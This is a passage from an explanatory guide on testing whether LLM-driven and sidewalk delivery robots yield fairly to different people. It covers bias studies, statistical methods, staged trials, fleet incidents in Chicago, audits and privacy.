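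Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with instructions for robots in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They gave GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model unfinished sentences in which only the description of the person changed, and measured the probability each model assigned to each possible ending. None of the sentences was about yielding, but two of the tasks come close.

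In one test, the robot has to decide how far from a person to stand. GPT-3.5 predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to stand far away, and Mistral predicted the same for atheist and Jewish people. "Far" counts as the harmful answer in this test because keeping away from someone can be a form of contempt. On a narrow sidewalk, though, the same answer might just give a person more room. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand which answers count as worse treatment.

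The other task is closer to right-of-way. The robot has to choose which of two guests in a hotel lobby to help with their luggage. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose a disabled guest over a nondisabled one, which a hotel might well want. But it also chose someone described as an adult over a child or an elderly person practically every time. A robot that yielded the same way would make children and elderly people wait for other adults, even though they have the least stamina.

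The hotel results also show how averages can mislead. Across all the ethnic groups, GPT-3.5 favoured White guests by only 7 percentage points. But it favoured a White guest over an "African American" one and a "Black" guest over a White one. It also treated "Romani" differently from "Gypsy", an often insulting word that can refer to the same people. Testers should therefore use several terms for each group and report the results separately. When a scene contains two people, testers should also run it with each person mentioned first, as Azeem and colleagues did, because a model may favour whoever comes first in the sentence.

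The models in this study are even older than FairYield's, so its percentages say little about current robots. Its method is still useful.

In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) tested an indoor application by asking GPT-4o to imagine being a caregiving robot for people described in 138 ways, such as "person with dementia". Its accounts of caring for disabled people were less positive in tone than those for age or ethnic groups, and used shorter sentences than those for ethnic groups. These differences may matter for a robot that talks to patients, but they don't mean that it would yield less readily to disabled people.

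Other work on robots supports testing for bias. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) recommends checking any language model in such a robot for bias, including bias against combinations of characteristics, both before and during use. *Robots, safety, and bias*, a list of publications by the research group Civic and Responsible AI, includes a simulation in which an assistive robot performed differently for people with different waist sizes. The difference arose partly because the robot had trained on an unbalanced mix of bodies and partly because the task was harder with some of them. There appears to be no published test of whether a sidewalk or indoor robot yields equally to people who differ only in how the text describes them.

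### Adapting the text test to a sidewalk robot

Such a test would be easy to build for robots that describe what they see in words. The models in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* write a description of the scene, a prediction and their reasoning before they choose an action. One description mentions "a person in black clothing ahead". A tester can replace those words with another description and see whether the action changes. The researchers score these models by how often they choose the correct action, which doesn't show whether the mistakes mostly affect one group.

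The scenes should come from places where the robot will work and give the passage width, the distances and everyone's speed. Many should be hard enough that the model's answer is uncertain, because the tester learns little from a scene in which it always yields. The possible actions should include stopping, entering, waiting at the edge, backing up and going around. The tester should also ask how long the robot will wait and how much room it will leave.

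FairYield's design needs one important change. A disability label such as "wheelchair user" names a group but also suggests that the person may need more time, and the model may respond to either. To separate the two effects, the tester can state the person's speed and vary it independently of the group. The following results for 500 versions of the scaffolding scene are invented.

| Person described | Robot lets them go first | Average time it allows |
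|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot at 1.4 m/s | 96% | 8.8 s |
| Adult on foot at 1.0 m/s | 95% | 12.3 s |
| Wheelchair user at 1.0 m/s | 88% | 12.3 s |

The first two rows differ only in speed. The robot allows the slower adult 3.5 seconds more, which is justified because they need an extra 3.4 seconds to walk 12 metres. Between the second and third rows, only the description changes, and nothing justifies the 7-point drop in how often the robot yields. A tester who compared just the first and last rows would see that the robot allows wheelchair users more time but yields to them less often, and couldn't tell whether the model was reacting to the wheelchair or to the speed.

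Since both versions use the same 500 scenes, the tester should compare them scene by scene. Let b be the number of scenes in which the robot yields only to the adult on foot, c the number in which it yields only to the wheelchair user, and n the total number of scenes. The difference in yield rates, with an approximate 95% confidence interval, is

(b − c) / n ± (1.96 / n) × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n)

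If b is 45 and c is 10, the difference is 7 points and the interval runs from 4.2 to 9.8. Scenes in which both people get the same answer count only towards n.

FairYield used chi-square tests, which don't account for this pairing. It also made many comparisons among its 13 disability descriptions and the original version. There are 91 possible pairs, and a 5% threshold would flag four or five of them on average even if the model treated everyone alike. Chance can't explain Qwen-3's results, since nearly all its pairs differed significantly, but it could explain an isolated small difference in another model. Testers should decide in advance which comparisons matter and how large a difference they will accept.

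For ethnicity, skin tone, religion and gender, the operator might require the whole interval to lie within 2 percentage points of zero when speed and space are the same. If the answer changes in 11% of scenes, as in the example above, the test would need more than 1,000 scenes to meet this requirement, even if the measured difference were zero. For disability and age, the limit should apply in one direction only. A wheelchair user may get more time or room than an adult moving at the same speed, but not less.

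The operator also needs a minimum yield rate for every group, or a robot that yields to nobody would pass the test. Under the sample rule for narrow places, the robot should let a person at the entrance go first in every scene, so any failure to yield is a fault, whichever group it affects.

If the fixed rule decides who goes first and the model can only add waiting time, the tester should check who gets the extra time. A model might add five seconds for "an elderly White man" and none for "an elderly Black man" moving at the same speed. Both men would get the time the rule guarantees, but the robot would wait longer for one of them because of his race.

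## Testing the whole robot before and after deployment

A robot whose language model passes a test like FairYield can still brake too late or stop in the wrong place, so the operator also has to test the complete machine. A sensible order is simulation, staged encounters, a supervised trial among the public, and then monitoring in service. Each step is closer to real use and exposes more people to the robot's mistakes, so testers should catch faults early. The published tests below used indoor robots, while the failures in service involved sidewalk delivery robots.

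### What to measure

Francis and colleagues set out eight principles for judging a robot that moves among people. Seven are goals, and the eighth, context, determines how much each of the others counts. Politeness matters less, for example, when a robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor. At the scaffolding, a tester could apply the principles like this:

| Principle | What to check |
|---|---|
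| Safety | The robot hits nobody and doesn't make anyone swerve into the road |
| Comfort | It keeps its distance and doesn't cut in |
| Legibility | A person at the far end can tell that it is waiting |
| Politeness | It doesn't hurry anyone who is slow |
| Social competency | It follows the law and the local passing side |
| Understanding others | It predicts correctly when a person with a walking frame will be out |
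| Proactivity | It ends a deadlock by backing up and signalling |
| Context | It is more cautious outside a nursery than outside an office |

A robot that drove smoothly and kept well clear of people could do well on most of these measures and still go first every time. Testers therefore need to measure separately who goes first.

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who waited | Note who slowed or stopped and who entered first | Someone who gave way 15 metres off may not appear to have waited |
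| For how long | Subtract the person's time with no robot there from their time with it | An average can hide one very long wait |
| Who changed course | Measure how far each party moved from its original path | A wheelchair user who can't turn aside scores zero |
| How close they came | Measure the smallest gap between their edges | A robot can block someone from far away |
| How the person rated it | Ask straight after the encounter | People who expect little may not mind waiting |

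Standard tests lack the second measure more often than the others. Francis and colleagues recommend measures that include the robot's own time to reach its goal and an "aggregated time" for a group of cooperating parties. If that group includes both robot and person, the aggregated time stays the same when the robot saves ten seconds by delaying the person ten seconds. They also list "stalled time", which counts patient waiting against the robot.

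Testers should report the longest waits as well as the average. If 99 people don't wait at all and one waits a minute, the average wait is 0.6 seconds.

### How little researchers agree

*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that proposed a way for robots to move among people. It found 33 different evaluation measures, even after merging those that differed only in a threshold. The 69 papers that used any of these measures used between one and nine each, and 36 of them gave no reason for their choice.

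None of the 33 metrics measures the time a person loses. Two come close to measuring priority: how often the robot passes in front of a moving person, and how far pedestrians turn from the direct line to their goal.

The review also gives reason to distrust claims that a new algorithm is better than existing ones. Twenty-six papers made such a claim, and 22 of them used at most two measures or compared the new algorithm with at most two others. Only 16 of the 85 papers had people rate a robot they had met, and only six of those included a competing algorithm.

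Chhetri and colleagues did not record the age or disability of the people who took part in the tests they reviewed. Some of the tests may have included children or wheelchair users, but a buyer can't assume so from the review. The review also covered only one database, IEEE Xplore, so its counts don't describe the whole field.

### Simulation

A simulator can run the scaffolding encounter thousands of times overnight, with people of different speeds and widths, without hurting anyone. It is therefore the best place to find mistakes in the rule itself, such as the weight of 1.2 that let the walking adult through and made the wheelchair user wait. Testers can also switch off one part of the software at a time, which could be dangerous around real people.

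Simulated people are a poor guide to how real ones will respond. Two of the eight simulated benchmarks that Francis and colleagues compared represent people as moving cylinders. HuNavSim, one of the more realistic, includes people who are curious, fearful or aggressive towards the robot. Others can replay recordings of real pedestrians, but a replayed pedestrian follows the same path whatever the robot does. If the robot cuts in front of one, the simulator records a collision or a near miss, even though a real person might have stopped and lost eight seconds.

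Testers can add people who hesitate, stop to rest or can't reverse to a test, but they still learn only how the robot handles behaviour they have thought of. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the engineer Vijay Kumar makes this point about delivery robots, which keep meeting situations that nobody has modelled.

### Staged encounters

Real people can surprise a robot in ways that simulated people don't. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes five short encounters that any laboratory can repeat and reports a trial of them with an indoor robot.

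When the robot and a person approach head-on, the robot should move aside early. Where their paths cross, it should slow down, stop, and set off again only when the person is out of sight. If both stop at the crossing and the person waves the robot through, it should go. At a narrow doorway, whoever arrives first goes first. At a blind corner, where the two surprise each other, the robot should yield or anticipate the meeting.

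The doorway rule conflicts with the custom of letting people out first. It also conflicts with the sample rule for narrow places, under which the robot would wait for a person about to arrive. Testers have to decide which rule applies before they start scoring.

After each run, participants rated four or five statements, such as "The robot made room for me to enter or exit", on a five-point scale. Over 20 head-on runs each, a standard planner averaged 2.2, while one that also learned from 300 demonstrations averaged 4.3. In one blind-corner run, the robot drove onto a person's foot. An onlooker could hardly have noticed and video would have missed it, but the person's ratings were plainly negative.

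The method has two weaknesses as a test of yielding. In the head-on encounter, the researchers told participants that the robot was expected to yield, so the runs can't measure how many people would otherwise have given way first. In Amsterdam, where pedestrians had no instructions, 97% gave way first. The second weakness is that none of the 21 statements covers whether the person had to wait, although a tester could easily add one that does.

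The evidence that the ratings are reliable is also weak, since the check for differences between people involved only three participants. Pirk and colleagues don't report whether anyone had a disability, but they place no restrictions on who plays the pedestrian, so the same encounters would work with wheelchair users.

### Toyota's test of politeness

In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) staged head-on and blind-corner encounters with a delivery robot for Woven City, Toyota's experimental town near Mount Fuji. The robot carries parcels through apartment buildings at 0.4 metres per second. Forty-two employees walked along a mock hallway 1.6 metres wide and rated the robot for safety, smoothness and politeness on seven-point scales.

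In the head-on encounters, the robot either kept going, slowed down within 1.2 metres of the person, stopped at that distance, or moved from the middle of the hallway to the left when the person was still 8 metres away. Moving aside early had an average politeness rating of 5.43, significantly higher than slowing down or keeping going, but not significantly higher than stopping. It was rated higher than all three for safety and smoothness.

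Timing probably explains much of this. If the robot reacts at 8 metres, someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second has 4.4 seconds before they meet, but only 0.7 seconds if it reacts at 1.2 metres. However, the robot that moved aside early also ended up 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the others, so people may have preferred it partly for the extra room. They didn't get through the hallway any faster.

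At the blind corner, where the robot couldn't detect anyone from 8 metres away, no behaviour was clearly best. Many participants barely noticed a difference.

The participants were all employees of the company, in their twenties to fifties. The researchers screened out anyone who had lived in Japan for less than a year or had had a traumatic experience with a robot. They also dropped the results of one participant who deliberately provoked the robot, although some residents' children may well do the same. Shiba and colleagues say that future studies should include children, older people and disabled people.

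Including a wheelchair user would have changed what the robot needed to do, as well as the ratings. The robot is 65 centimetres wide, so even if it touched the wall it would leave only 95 centimetres of the hallway clear, 4 more than the wheelchair user needs. Moving aside is polite to an adult on foot in that hallway, but for a wheelchair user the robot would have to wait somewhere else.

### How many encounters a fair comparison needs

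Suppose a robot yields to adults on foot in 95% of encounters and to wheelchair users in 90%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two yield rates, the number of encounters needed in each group to detect the gap is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The answer is 432 encounters per group.

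If one encounter in 200 involves a wheelchair user, the operator would have to record 86,400 encounters on the street to get 432 with wheelchair users. Fifty robots that each have 20 encounters a day would take 86 days to record that many. By then they would have failed to yield to about 43 of the wheelchair users.

Staged tests are much quicker. Each of Pirk and colleagues' runs takes 35 to 85 seconds, including the questions, so 864 runs would take about 8 to 20 hours, plus setup time.

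Using the same few people over and over would undermine the result, because encounters with one person tend to turn out alike. To correct for this, the tester multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of encounters per person and r is the correlation between them. With eight encounters each and an r of 0.1, the test needs about 735 encounters per group, or 92 people. Few operators could recruit 92 wheelchair users.

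A smaller operator can test against a fixed standard instead. A robot that fails to yield 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of yielding in 59 independent encounters in a row. So if a robot yields to 59 different wheelchair users in a row, its failure rate with them is probably below 5%. This tests whether the robot follows the sample rule, but it doesn't compare two groups.

### A supervised trial

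In a supervised trial, the robot moves among people who haven't rehearsed, while somebody stands ready to stop it. These people should be new to the robot. Some of the researchers whom Francis and colleagues consulted had seen robots hit visitors after the robots had run well around the development team. The team had probably learned to keep clear of them without realising it. A hospital could make the same mistake by trying out a cart only among its own porters.

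A trial also shows how often narrow encounters happen and how people behave without instructions. Some observers should stand away from the robot, because its log won't include a person who saw it from a distance and crossed the road. But a trial of a few weeks will include few wheelchair users, so it can't replace the staged tests.

Supervision can hide how the robot would have behaved on its own. If a remote operator takes over at every doorway, the yield rate measures the operator's behavior. Human control can also cause failures. According to GRASP Lab, two delivery robots broke the glass of bus shelters in Chicago within three days in March 2026. Serve, which ran one of them, said that three sensors had failed at once. Coco, which ran the other, said that poor light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to drive through the shelter. The trial log should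 therefore record who was in control at each moment.

Testing the whole robot matters more as companies withdraw their operators. According to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026), Coco's next model drives itself without relying on remote drivers and can reach 13 mph on streets and in cycle lanes. A good record from the older, remotely driven robots is therefore weak evidence of how the new one will yield.

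### When a whole fleet gets in the way

Every test so far involves one robot at a time. At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots bunched together and blocked a Chicago sidewalk. The company apologised and blamed a "deployment error" that made them all change route at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Residents in the area were already frustrated about blocked sidewalks, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026).

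Coco's explanation leaves open whether any robot broke its own rules, and perhaps none did. Under the sample rule, a robot may delay a person by up to one second. Six robots in a line could each stay within that limit and together delay the person by six seconds. Two robots might also pull in at opposite edges of the sidewalk at once, each find too little room beside it, back up, and repeat the manoeuvre a few metres further on.

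Operators should test the dispatch software that sends robots out, as well as the planner inside each one. They can simulate the whole fleet leaving its station when a street closes, then repeat the exercise with real robots in a yard. Useful measures are the clear width past the entire group, the time until a wheelchair user can get by, and the total delay to one person on one trip. Sending robots out at intervals and limiting how many may wait on one block would prevent much of the blocking and delay.

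### Logs, complaints and audits

Once in service, each robot should log every encounter at a narrow place. The record should include the distance at which the robot first detected the person, the speed and width it measured, who entered first, how long each party waited, how close they came and who changed course. It should also include any exception the robot applied, whether software or a person was in control, and the software version.

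The version matters because fixes can have side effects. After its crash, Serve made its robots slow down near bus shelters. That is sensible, but a slower robot also occupies a narrow passage for longer. Operators should repeat the staged encounters after every update that affects movement.

Complaints can cover events missing from the robot's log, such as a person turning back before the robot detected them. In December 2025 Chicago, where about 100 delivery robots operate, added a delivery robot category to 311, its non-emergency line. A useful complaint form has fields for where and when the encounter happened and what the person had to do, plus an optional one for whether they use a mobility aid. The robot's number should also be optional, because a blind person can't read it and the operator can identify the robot from the time and place.

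The number of complaints is hard to interpret without knowing how many narrow encounters the fleet had. Ten complaints in a month could mean a serious problem if there were 1,000 encounters, or a minor one if there were 100,000. Complaints may also fall because people have given up complaining or now avoid the street.

Public registers of AI incidents are less useful for this purpose. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) covers the broken bus shelters and notes that nobody was injured. A register would probably miss an incident in which a wheelchair user had to reverse six metres for a robot, because nothing would be broken and there would probably be no viral video.

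An outside auditor, whom the operator doesn't choose, should have access to the raw logs, not just a summary. The auditor should also watch randomly chosen stretches of video, because a robot that fails to detect someone won't log an encounter with them. The auditor should try to match each complaint to a log entry and find out why if there isn't one. A city can require this access in its permit.

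The best check is to send people with different mobility aids along the robots' normal routes without telling the company, so its staff can't prepare. The testers can then report whether they had to wait.

### Recording who people are

To compare how robots treat different groups in service, an operator would have to record which group each pedestrian belongs to. Many people would object. Two lawsuits filed on 9 October 2026 already accuse Coco and Serve of breaking Illinois's biometric privacy law by scanning customers' faces and hands without consent, according to Oberoi in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*. The complaints also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of passersby. Both companies deny the accusations. The suits seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one,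 so the total could grow quickly on a busy sidewalk.

Automatic labels would also make the comparison less accurate. If the software recognised 90% of wheelchair users in the 86,400 street encounters and wrongly applied the label to 1% of everybody else, it would label 389 wheelchair users correctly and 860 other people wrongly. More than two thirds of the people logged as wheelchair users would not be wheelchair users, and the 5-point gap in yield rates would appear as a gap of about 1.6 points.

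Speed is better to record. The operator can compare yield rates for people moving slower and faster than a threshold such as 1.1 metres per second, as long as the robot measures their speed before they react to it. This needs no stored images and would reveal a planner that makes slow people wait. It can't reveal unequal treatment based on skin tone or religion, or unequal treatment of a blind person walking at an ordinary pace. For those cases, the operator should rely on staged tests with paid volunteers who have agreed to say which groups they belong to.

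The operator should delete ordinary video within days, after the auditor has drawn a sample, and keep only clips linked to a complaint or an incident. The auditor can label the sample by hand and keep the totals. Even totals can identify someone, such as the only wheelchair user who takes a particular street to work every morning, so the published figures should cover a whole district and at least a month.
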